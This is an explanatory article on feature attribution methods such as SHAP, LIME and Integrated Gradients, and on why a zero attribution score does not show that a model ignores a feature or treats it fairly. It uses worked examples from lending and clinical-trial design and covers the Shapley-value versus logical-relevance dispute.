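# Misreadings of feature attribution scores: zero as irrelevance, zero as fairness, and other invalid inferences

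## How feature attribution scores are computed

Feature attribution methods help explain what a trained machine learning model does with a particular input. They give each input variable a signed number that represents its contribution to the model's output. The best-known methods, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, appeared in 2016 and 2017, and people apply them to models for credit scoring, medical diagnosis and image recognition, among other uses. Because of how these methods compute scores, a score of zero does not establish that the model ignores a variable or, if the variable is a loan applicant's sex, that the model is fair.

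A lender might use a model to estimate how likely an applicant is to default. The model is a function f, and its inputs x₁, x₂, and so on are called features. Each feature is a single variable, such as income or credit score. Features are pixels in an image classifier and words in a text classifier. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) trained a default model with five features on data from Lending Club, a loan marketplace. The model estimated one high-income borrower's risk of default at 0.28, which was too high for approval under a cut-off that accepts 15% of applications. The borrower would probably want to know which features produced the 0.28.

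An attribution score is the number that a method assigns to one feature for one prediction. Every score involves a comparison with a baseline, which is a reference input or a set of them, because 0.28 is high or low only relative to something else. Merrick and Taly computed the borrower's scores twice, first against all applications and then against only those the model would accept.

| | Baseline: all applications | Baseline: accepted applications |
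|---|---|---|
| Average output over the baseline | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address feature | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Each column adds up to 0.27, which differs from the model's 0.28 only because of rounding. Both columns use the same model and borrower but different comparisons. The procedure is post-hoc, meaning that it queries a finished model without changing it.

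### Shapley values

The scores in the table are Shapley values, which come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when what each member adds depends on who else is there. In the machine-learning version, the features are the members and the model's output is the earnings.

The division needs a value function, written v. For any set S of features, v(S) is what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. A model cannot run on half an input, so something has to stand in for the unknown features. The simplest rule, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley, borrows the missing values from a single baseline input. With d features in all, the Shapley value of feature i is then

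φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

Suppose no features are known at first, and they are then revealed one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in v when i is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S are revealed before i.

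Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use an example small enough to compute by hand. The model multiplies two features, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). One can think of a crude lending rule that approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a bank account. With nothing known, v is 0·0 = 0. With only x₁ known, v is 1·0 = 0, and with only x₂ known it is 0·1 = 0. With both known it is 1. Two features can arrive in two orders:

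| Order of arrival | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| Average (the score) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Whichever feature is added last gets all the credit, so each ends up with 1/2. The two features in this example interact, meaning that one feature's effect on the output depends on the other's value. An additive model, which is a sum of single-feature functions, has no interactions, so the order in which features are added doesn't affect the scores as long as the missing values come from a fixed baseline.

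If the baseline is instead (1, 0) and everything else stays the same, the input and the baseline agree on x₁. Revealing x₁ then changes nothing in either order, so the scores become 0 and 1. Sarpong and Commey regard both sets of scores as valid, each for its own baseline.

A model with d features has 2ᵈ sets of features to evaluate, over a million for twenty features. Software therefore usually estimates the average from a sample of the sets or orders. For models built from decision trees, though, an algorithm called TreeSHAP finds the exact values in a reasonable time.

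What recommends this particular way of sharing credit is a theorem. Shapley's division has four properties:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Linearity: if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to v, whichever other features are known, get the same score.
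- The null-player property: a feature that never changes v, whichever other features are known, scores zero.

Shapley proved that no other division has all four properties. Any value function that is 0 when no features are known is a weighted sum of elementary functions, each of which equals 1 if every feature in some group is known and 0 otherwise. For each elementary function, the null-player property gives features outside the group a score of 0, while symmetry and completeness force those in the group to share the 1 equally. By linearity, a feature's score for the original function is the same weighted sum of its scores for the elementary ones. The product example with baseline (0, 0) is an elementary function with a group of two features, so each gets half.

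*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the theorem into machine learning under the name SHAP. Its version assumes completeness (which it calls local accuracy), a rule that absent features score zero, and consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if its contribution rises or stays the same in every context. Lundberg and Lee held that these assumptions made symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gave a counterexample and restored symmetry as an assumption, which corrects the proof without changing the Shapley formula. Sundararajan and Najmi emphasize a more serious limitation, which is that the theorem determines a unique division only after someone has chosen a value function. Different choices give different scores for the same prediction, and the theorem can be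 cited in support of any of them.

### Two ways to fill in what is unknown

SHAP normally compares an input with a whole dataset, and its two versions fill in unknown features differently. Here, x_S denotes the known values, X is a random row of the dataset, X_R is that row's values for the remaining features, and E is an average over rows.

Interventional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

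Suppose income is the only known feature and the applicant earns $200,000. Interventional SHAP keeps the income at $200,000, takes the other features from randomly drawn applicants, regardless of their income, and averages the model's outputs. Conditional SHAP averages only over applicants who earn about $200,000, whose debts and credit scores probably differ from other applicants'. The two versions give the same scores when the features are statistically independent. Features in most real data are dependent, so the choice of version affects what a score means.

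Merrick and Taly showed that the interventional version equals the average of the scores computed with each row of the dataset in turn as the single baseline. Lundberg and Lee noted that, for a linear model, it reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). If a linear model adds 0.02 to the estimated risk for each recently opened account, and an applicant has opened eight against an average of three, the score is 0.02 × (8 − 3) = 0.10.

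Both versions are called SHAP, which has caused much confusion. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditional averages but suggested approximating them as if the features were independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, then argued that this approximation was the right definition because it describes what happens when someone sets the known inputs by hand and lets the others vary as usual. Usage is still not uniform. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the interventional version has become dominant and that the most common open-source packages compute it, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Whitehouse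 and colleagues are more specific, since they point to the software, but anyone reading a SHAP chart still has to find out which version produced it.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Scores for a neural network can be computed with less computation. The network's output usually changes smoothly with its inputs, so its slope in each feature, the gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ, can serve as the score. But a slope describes the function only near the input. In the product example, the slopes at (1, 1) are 1 and 1. They add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1 from the baseline, so completeness fails. A slope can also be zero merely because the function levelled off between the baseline and the input.

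Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up the slopes along the way instead. Their method, Integrated Gradients, draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to feature i along the line between them, and the factor in front is the change in feature i from baseline to input. A computer approximates the integral in 20 to 300 steps. The baseline for an image is often an all-black picture, on the assumption that the network detects nothing in it.

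In the product example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The slope in x₁ is x₂, which equals α along this line, and the average of α between 0 and 1 is 1/2. Since x₁ changes by 1, it scores 1/2, and so does x₂ by the same calculation. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here partly by coincidence. If the model is instead x₁²·x₂, with the same input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂, because the slope in x₁ is steeper along the line. Baseline Shapley still gives 1/2 to each, since neither feature changes the output without the other.

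Integrated Gradients is linear, and it satisfies completeness by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also satisfies symmetry, meaning that two features get equal scores if they are interchangeable in the model and equal to each other in both the input and the baseline. A variable that the function does not depend on always scores zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this condition Sensitivity(b), and it is the counterpart to the null-player property.

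### LIME

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is based on the idea that a complicated model may look simple near a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model to the original model's outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original input and using only a limited number of features. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

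Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. That is attribution at its most useful, as a pointer to something odd that a person can then check against the data. ("Posting" turned out to occur in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.)

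LIME's scores do not in general have the Shapley properties, because they depend on how LIME weights the copies. Lundberg and Lee found the one weighting that makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when there is no penalty for complexity. Their Kernel SHAP algorithm uses this weighting.

### From one prediction to the whole model

All the scores so far are local, meaning that each concerns one prediction. People often want a global ranking of features as well, and the usual way to get one is to compute local scores for many inputs and average their absolute values, E|φᵢ(X)|. Whitehouse and colleagues name this mean absolute SHAP value, along with the mean of the squared scores, as the most common choice. If the signs were kept, a feature that scores +0.1 for half the applicants and −0.1 for the other half would average zero. A global score doesn't describe any particular applicant,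 and Ribeiro and colleagues warned early on that a feature can be important globally and unimportant for a given input, or the reverse.

### The direction of the null-player property

Of the four Shapley properties, only the null-player property seems to connect a score of zero with irrelevance. It is a conditional: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ = 0. Sundararajan and Najmi read all the axioms as conditionals, with an antecedent about the function (here, no contribution) and a consequent about the scores (here, a zero score). In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) draw a related distinction between the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect and the kind that a zero from it establishes.

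The null-player property supports one valid inference, that a feature with a nonzero exact score must change v when added to at least one subset of the other features. This does not show that the model uses the feature, because under conditional SHAP a feature the model never uses can change v if it is correlated with one the model does use. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) therefore adds an axiom, the functional null, which requires a score of zero for any variable the model does not depend on. Conditional SHAP violates this axiom even though it satisfies the null-player property.

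The converse, that a feature with a zero score contributes nothing, is not one of the properties, and it is false. A score is an average, so a feature that raises v in some orders of arrival and lowers it by as much in others also scores zero. Even a feature that never changes v can still affect the model's output. In the product example with the baseline at (1, 0), revealing x₁ changed nothing and x₁ scored zero, yet setting x₁ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0. Most misreadings of attribution scores assume the converse. A lender who sees a zero score for an applicant's sex and concludes that the model does not use sex is relying on a guarantee that neither Shapley's theorem nor the axioms behind Integrated Gradients provide.

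## Why a zero score does not show that the model ignores a feature

Medical researchers have made this inference in print. Liu and colleagues (*Nature*, 2021) asked whether lung cancer trials exclude more patients than necessary. Eligibility criteria rule out people with, for example, abnormal laboratory results or certain earlier illnesses, which slows recruitment and leaves doctors unsure whether the results hold for everyone else. Their program, Trial Pathfinder, simulates finished trials from ordinary patients' health records and can apply any combination of the criteria. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the trials' criteria.

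Liu and colleagues scored each criterion with a Shapley value, although they had no trained model to explain. The criteria took the place of features, and v(S) was the hazard ratio among the patients who met every criterion in S. (A hazard ratio compares the death rate under the new treatment with the rate under the alternative, so a ratio below 1 means a lower death rate under the new treatment.) A criterion's score was the change in the hazard ratio when that criterion was added, averaged over all orders of adding the criteria. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes the team's conclusion that criteria with scores close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival".

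A feature's score is an average of its effects, so it can be zero when those effects cancel out. Suppose a trial has two criteria, and the first lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10 when applied alone but raises it by 0.10 when added to the second. The first criterion's score is zero, yet dropping it from the full trial would lower the hazard ratio by 0.10. Bilodeau and colleagues also dispute reading a zero score as irrelevance, using a theorem about features that vary over a range. The theorem does not strictly cover a criterion that is either on or off, but the example above does not depend on it.

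Liu and colleagues could have justified the statement by showing that each difference HR(S ∪ {i}) − HR(S) was small. To decide which criteria to drop, it is enough to recompute the hazard ratio without them. Liu's team did relax criteria together, and Zhang and colleagues report that this doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the risk ratio for overall survival by 0.05. The recommendation was therefore better supported than the claim about individual criteria.

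A later paper, *Data-driven trial design* (Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues, 2026), applied a modified version of the method to asthma and to COPD, a chronic lung disease. It also took scores close to zero to mean no significant effect, but it added a check by recomputing the treatment effect with fewer criteria. The ratio of flare-up rates moved from 0.51 to 0.35 for COPD, keeping 9 of 29 criteria, and from 0.48 to 0.43 for asthma, keeping 10 of 21. The paper describes these changes as less than 10%, but they are 31% and 10%. The COPD comparison is noisy because only 4,333 patients met all 29 criteria. The rule for dropping criteria also removes some with positive scores, so the near-zero ones may not be responsible for the shift.

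A score near zero can also mean that the criterion applies to almost nobody in the data. In the asthma records, the exclusion for allergen immunotherapy removed 3 of 993,427 comparison patients and 1 of the 11,041 who took the drug. Its score would almost certainly have been zero however such patients respond to treatment. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024), which applies the method to multiple myeloma, treats any criterion that excludes fewer than 5% of patients as lacking enough evidence for a decision. It also suggests assessing groups of criteria together to capture how they interact.

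The same reading is common for ordinary prediction models. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning*, which analyses two international trials, states that a SHAP value of zero means the feature contributed nothing to that patient's prediction. A feature that the model uses can still score zero in at least six ways.

### The input matches the baseline

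Suppose a model computes f = 3·income + savings, and the average income in the data is 5, in tens of thousands of dollars. For an applicant with an income of 5, the interventional SHAP score for income is 3 × (5 − 5) = 0, even though each extra unit of income would add 3 to the output. An applicant with an income of 6 gets an income score of 3. The model treats both applicants' incomes the same way, and the zero means only that the first applicant's income is average. A different baseline could make the score nonzero, as it did for the income of Merrick and Taly's borrower.

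A feature is guaranteed to score zero if the baseline is a single input with the same value for that feature, as with x₁ in the product example with baseline (1, 0). Integrated Gradients multiplies the feature's average slope by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero in this case. With an all-black baseline, every black pixel in an image therefore scores exactly zero. This includes the black pixels in the middle of a white handwritten 0, even though they help to make the digit a 0, since a white bar across them would make it look like an 8.

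If the baseline is a whole dataset and the model has one feature, the score is zero wherever the model's output equals its average over that dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues plot several one-feature models that all score zero at the same input but behave quite differently around it. In a simple version, a feature x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the input is x = 0.5. The models |x|, 1 − |x| and the constant 1/2 all output 0.5 at that input and average 0.5 overall, so x scores zero in each. Raising x slightly would raise the output of |x|, lower that of 1 − |x| and leave the constant unchanged.

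### Contributions cancel across subsets

A zero can also arise when the input is far from average. Consider a model with two yes/no features and these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. When neither feature is known, v is the average of all four cells, which is also 1. When only x₁ is known, v is the average of the bottom row, and when only x₂ is known, it is the average of the right-hand column. Both of these averages are 0.5.

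| Order of arrival | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 |
| Average (the score) | 0 | 0 |

Both features score zero, yet flipping either one changes the output from 1 to 0. Conditional SHAP gives the same scores because the features are independent.

The exact zero is a coincidence. Let a be the effect of switching x₁ from 0 to 1 when x₂ = 1, and b the same effect when x₂ = 0. At (1, 1) the score of x₁ is (3a + b)/8. In the table a = 1 and b = −3, so the two terms cancel exactly. Any other ratio between a and b would give a nonzero score, but it could still be small. If the 3 in the table were 3.1, each feature would score −0.0125, which would look like roughly zero on most charts, yet flipping a feature would still change the output from 1 to 0.

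If the outputs can only be 0 or 1, then a and b can only be −1, 0 or 1, and two features can't cancel in this way, but three can. Let the output be 1 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and 0 when both are 0. When only x₂ is 1, the output equals x₁, and when only x₃ is 1, it equals 1 − x₁. Again all inputs are equally likely, and the input being explained is (1, 1, 1). Revealing x₁ after x₂ alone raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it after x₃ alone lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5. These changes cancel, and revealing x₁ in any other order changes nothing, so its score is zero.

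A feature is "relevant", in the technical sense used here, if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that is enough to fix the output. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for every odd number of yes/no features, three or more, there is a function and an input for which a relevant feature gets a Shapley value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checks all 65,536 yes/no functions of four features and finds such cases in 7,800 of them, or 11.9%. Relevance is a stricter condition than the function depending on the feature, so this count, if anything, understates how many of these functions produce a misleading zero.

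That figure can't be carried over to trained models. It gives every possible function the same weight, whereas training heavily favours some functions. It also covers functions that output only 0 or 1, which produce exact ties more easily than functions with continuous outputs. Raskutti and colleagues know of no work on causal Shapley values that shows cancellation to be frequent in practice, and of none that gives a general condition that rules it out.

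In some cases, a zero score does mean that all of a feature's contributions are zero. This holds when adding the feature can only change v in one direction, because there are then no contributions of opposite sign to cancel in the average. Raskutti and colleagues note that a value function based on the best achievable prediction error meets this condition, since additional information can't make the best prediction worse. The average outputs that SHAP uses don't meet it, and neither do hazard ratios.

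A lender could draw a limited conclusion from a zero score for income if it forced the model's estimated risk never to rise with income. If the score compares the applicant with a single baseline that has a lower income, a zero then shows that changing income from the baseline value to the applicant's does not affect the estimated risk, at least while each other feature has either its baseline value or the applicant's. This guarantee does not hold when the score compares the applicant with a whole dataset, because some people in the data earn more than the applicant and others earn less, so the comparisons have opposite signs and can cancel out.

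Replacing the average with another summary can also produce false zeros. MinShap, a recent method, scores a feature by its smallest contribution to predictive accuracy instead of its average one. Raskutti and colleagues tested it on simulated data in which six features, multiplied together in pairs, determined the outcome. MinShap gave all six a score of zero because each feature contributes nothing without its partner.

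### Slopes cancel along the path

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, so positive and negative slopes can cancel. For f(x) = x(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 1, the output rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. The first half of the path contributes +0.25 and the second half −0.25, so the score is zero. Yet moving x from 1 to 0.5 would raise the output from 0 to 0.25. A drug that works best at a medium dose would have a curve like this.

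When a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the whole change in output from baseline to input, which here is 0 − 0. Shapley values with the same baseline also give zero. Adding up the absolute values of the slopes would give 0.5, but the scores would then no longer sum to the change in output. Averaging absolute scores over many people does not help either, because the positive and negative slopes have already cancelled within each score.

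Sundararajan and colleagues partly guard against misleading zeros with their axiom Sensitivity(a), which requires a feature to have a nonzero score when the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and their outputs differ. The axiom doesn't apply to x(1 − x), where the two outputs are equal. It also doesn't apply when more than one feature differs from the baseline, as in almost any image compared with a black one.

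### The output has levelled off

Methods that use only the slope at the input can give a score of zero to a feature that affects the output, because the output may have levelled off before reaching that input. Let f(x) = min(x, 1) and let the input be x = 3. The slope there is 0, but the output is 1 and would be 0 if x were 0. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 correctly gives x a score of 1, because it multiplies the distance from the baseline, 3, by the average slope along the path, 1/3.

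In a classifier, this problem is worst for the most confident predictions. Many classifiers turn an internal total z into a probability p with the S-shaped function p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the slope is 0.25, and at p = 0.999 it is about 0.001, so every feature's gradient shrinks by a factor of about 250.

Raskutti and colleagues saw the effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They took the five images of a 0 that the network classified most confidently and the five it classified least confidently, and drew saliency maps, which show the size of the slope for each pixel. The maps were close to zero for the confident predictions. Integrated Gradients still produced clear patterns for the same images because it included large slopes partway along the path.

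A zero slope supports a narrow claim about small changes to a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether a small enough change matters, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not reliably show this. How far the claim extends depends on how the model behaves around the input. The slope of x² is zero at x = 0, but any move away from 0 raises the output. The slope of min(x, 1) is zero at x = 3, and the output stays the same until x falls below 1. A model that doesn't use x at all also has a zero slope, so the slope at one input can't distinguish these cases.

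### Features back each other up

Some methods score a feature by removing it and measuring the change in the output. Suppose a lender's model f approves anyone who has a salary or a guarantor, so f is 1 if x₁ (salary) or x₂ (guarantor) is 1, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant who has both, removing either one leaves the output at 1. Each feature therefore scores zero, even though removing both changes the output to 0.

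Shapley values avoid this zero because they also count the order in which a feature is added first. With baseline (0, 0), whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so each scores 1/2. The features also score 1/2 each in the product example, where approval required both, so the scores alone don't show whether the applicant would still be approved without one of the features.

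*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) makes this point in general terms, that individual Shapley values cannot reveal redundancy or synergy among features. An extension, the Shapley interaction index, can. For two features it is

v(both) − v(x₁ alone) − v(x₂ alone) + v(neither).

It equals 1 for the product model and −1 for the "or" model. For the four-cell table above, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 1, so it detects an interaction that the two zero scores do not show.

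Retraining the model after each removal doesn't solve the problem. Raskutti and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on six features in three nearly identical pairs, and added twelve features of pure noise. They scored each feature by leave-one-covariate-out importance, which measures how much the prediction error grows when the model is retrained without that feature. The six real features scored so low that they could not be told apart from the noise features, because each one's partner supplied almost the same information.

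Researchers who study the internals of language models face a similar difficulty when they switch off one component, such as an attention head, to see whether the output changes. If other components compensate, the output may barely change even though the component was contributing to it. Switching off components in groups is a better test, but the number of possible groups grows as quickly as the number of subsets in the Shapley formula.

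### The method or the chart leaves the feature out

Some features get a zero score only because the explanation limits how many features it includes. LIME, for example, limits the number of features in its linear model and gives the rest no coefficient. If a model adds up four independent yes/no features with weights 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the explanation is limited to three, it leaves out the last one, even though switching that feature on still adds 2 to the model's output.

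Which features get left out can be close to arbitrary. The lasso, a common way of fitting a linear model with few features, penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. When Raskutti and colleagues ran it on their three pairs of near-identical features, it gave one feature in each pair a coefficient of zero, although the formula that generated the outcome weighted both equally.

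A chart can leave out features that affect the output, even when the method scores every feature. Suppose a chart shows only the ten largest of fifty scores. If those ten features score 0.02 each and the other forty score 0.01 each, the visible features account for 0.2 of the output and the hidden ones for 0.4. Rounding has a similar but smaller effect. In a table with two decimal places, 0.00 stands for anything between −0.005 and 0.005, and several such features together could change whether an applicant meets a cut-off.

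### What a nonzero score establishes

If a model's output never changes with feature j, whatever values the other features have, interventional SHAP does give j a score of zero. The average output is the same whether j comes from the applicant or from a random row of the data, so v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every set S. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this property uninformativeness. So a nonzero exact interventional score shows that the model depends on the feature somewhere. The same holds for Integrated Gradients, because of Sensitivity(b), but not for conditional SHAP, which can give a nonzero score to an unused feature that is correlated with a used one.

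The score has to be exact because some estimates contain noise. Software that samples random orders and measures each change directly always gives an unused feature a zero, since every measured change is zero. But Kernel SHAP fits a regression to a sample of subsets, and it can give an unused feature a small nonzero score by chance. For the digit images, Raskutti and colleagues used 7,300 of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible subsets of pixels in a 784-pixel picture. A tiny score from such a sample doesn't show whether the model uses the feature.

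A nonzero score may also come from inputs that never occur in reality. Sarpong and Commey point out that if two features are always equal in the data, interventional SHAP still runs the model on inputs where they differ. For example, if f = 11x₁ − 10x₂ and x₁ = x₂ in every real case, the model's output for real cases is always x₁. Yet the input (1, 1) gets scores of 11 and −10 against a baseline of (0, 0). The −10 correctly shows that the formula contains x₂, but no real applicant's x₂ could change while x₁ stayed the same.

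The direct way to test whether a model ignores a feature is to change that feature, hold the rest fixed and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ for even one pair of inputs, the model does not ignore the feature. Equal outputs support the claim that it does, but don't prove it. The changes also have to be large enough to produce a measurable difference, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that with very small steps, limited numerical precision kept the output from changing at all. Some models can be checked more quickly. For example, a decision tree ignores a feature if none of its splits use it.

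## The dispute over Shapley values and logical relevance

Since 2023, the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have argued that misleading zeros are part of a larger fault, and that SHAP's version of the Shapley value is the wrong measure of a feature's importance. Their argument uses exact scores for models small enough to check by hand, so sampling error does not affect it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares such scores with a definition of importance based on logic.

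A set of features is sufficient for a model's output on a given input if fixing those features at their values in that input guarantees the same output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one of its features makes it insufficient. Marques-Silva and Huang call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. As in the previous section, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

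Suppose again that a lender's model approves anyone who has a salary or a guarantor. For an applicant with a salary and no guarantor, the salary alone is enough for approval, so the guarantor feature is irrelevant. For an applicant with both, either one is enough, so both features are relevant. Relevance concerns a single prediction, so the guarantor feature can be irrelevant for one applicant even though the model depends on it in general.

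One can also define relevance through changes to the input. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, prove that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the output. An irrelevant feature never needs to be held fixed to preserve the output or changed to alter it.

### A relevant feature with a score of zero

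Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give an example with two yes/no features. The model has these outputs:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Fixing x₁ at 1 leaves only the bottom row, where both outputs are 1, so x₁ is sufficient by itself. Fixing x₂ at 1 leaves the right-hand column, where the output can be 2 or 1. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₁}, which makes x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant.

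SHAP needs the average output for each set of known features:

- Nothing known: (−2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5
- Only x₁ known: (1 + 1)/2 = 1
- Only x₂ known: (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5
- Both known: 1

| Order of arrival | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 |
| Average (the score) | 0 | 0.5 |

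The feature that fixes the output, x₁, scores 0, and the irrelevant feature, x₂, receives the entire attribution. With a single baseline of (0, 0), x₁ would score 1 instead of 0, but x₂ would score 2 and still rank higher.

*Explainability is NOT a Game*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, gives a more realistic example. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the rest, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for other arts students, and 0 for students of humanities or sciences. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone determines the prediction, yet its Shapley value is 0, while urban household gets 0.08 and field of study gets −0.5. Changing the 7 to 3 and the 4 to 2 gives honours status the largest Shapley value, 0.28, although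 the model still predicts 1 for every honours student.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Huang and Marques-Silva define four ways in which scores and relevance can conflict for a prediction. They checked every yes/no function of four features for all four kinds of conflict, treating all inputs as equally likely. This check produced the 11.9% in the previous section.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case |
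|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score, ignoring signs, than a relevant one | 61.7% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one scores zero | 4.0% |

These percentages overstate how often a single prediction is affected, because each function has 16 inputs and is counted if the problem occurs for even one of them. Of the 1,048,576 predictions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10%, and a relevant feature scored zero in at most 4%.

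Nonzero scores for irrelevant features are so common because SHAP also counts orders in which the deciding feature is added late. The three-feature function in the previous section copies x₂ when x₁ is 1 and copies x₃ when x₁ is 0. At the input (1, 0, 1) it copies x₂, so x₃ does not affect the output. But x₃ still scores 1/8, because in some orders it is added before x₁, when the model could still copy x₃.

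An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. In an example from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the output is 1 only if x₄ is 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. One could think of x₄ as a complete application form, without which the lender approves nobody. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and it would still be 0 if the form were incomplete. Yet x₄ has a score of 0.17, while the three features that cause the refusal have scores of −0.12 each.

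The same paper proves that the other three mismatches, like misleading zeros, occur in functions with arbitrarily many features. It also gives lower bounds on the number of such functions, which grow very fast with the number of features but are a tiny share of the total. With five features, at least 14 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible functions have a relevant feature that scores zero. The true number may be far higher, because the bound is loose.

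Trained models are better evidence of what users would meet. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six small benchmark datasets with only yes/no features and examined all 3,200 possible inputs. Depending on the dataset, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for between 3% and 59% of inputs. No relevant feature scored zero for any of them. (The SHAP package, which approximates the scores, put the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 of the 3,200.)

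*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* later reported tests on two decision trees from earlier publications. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For models built from five other datasets, the share of such inputs ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The paper reports only two inputs, both to the meningitis tree, for which a relevant feature scored zero. Misleading rankings were therefore common in these models and misleading zeros were rare, but the models were all small and the tests weighted every combination of feature values equally.

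### Regression and smooth models

Some of the early examples treat class labels as quantities. That makes sense when the label is a count, such as a number of activities, but not for categories such as "cat" and "dog", whose numbering is arbitrary. In many applications the output is a probability or another continuous quantity, so Létoffé and colleagues looked for the same mismatches in regression models. They count two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. Without a tolerance, hardly any set of features would be sufficient in a model whose output varies continuously.

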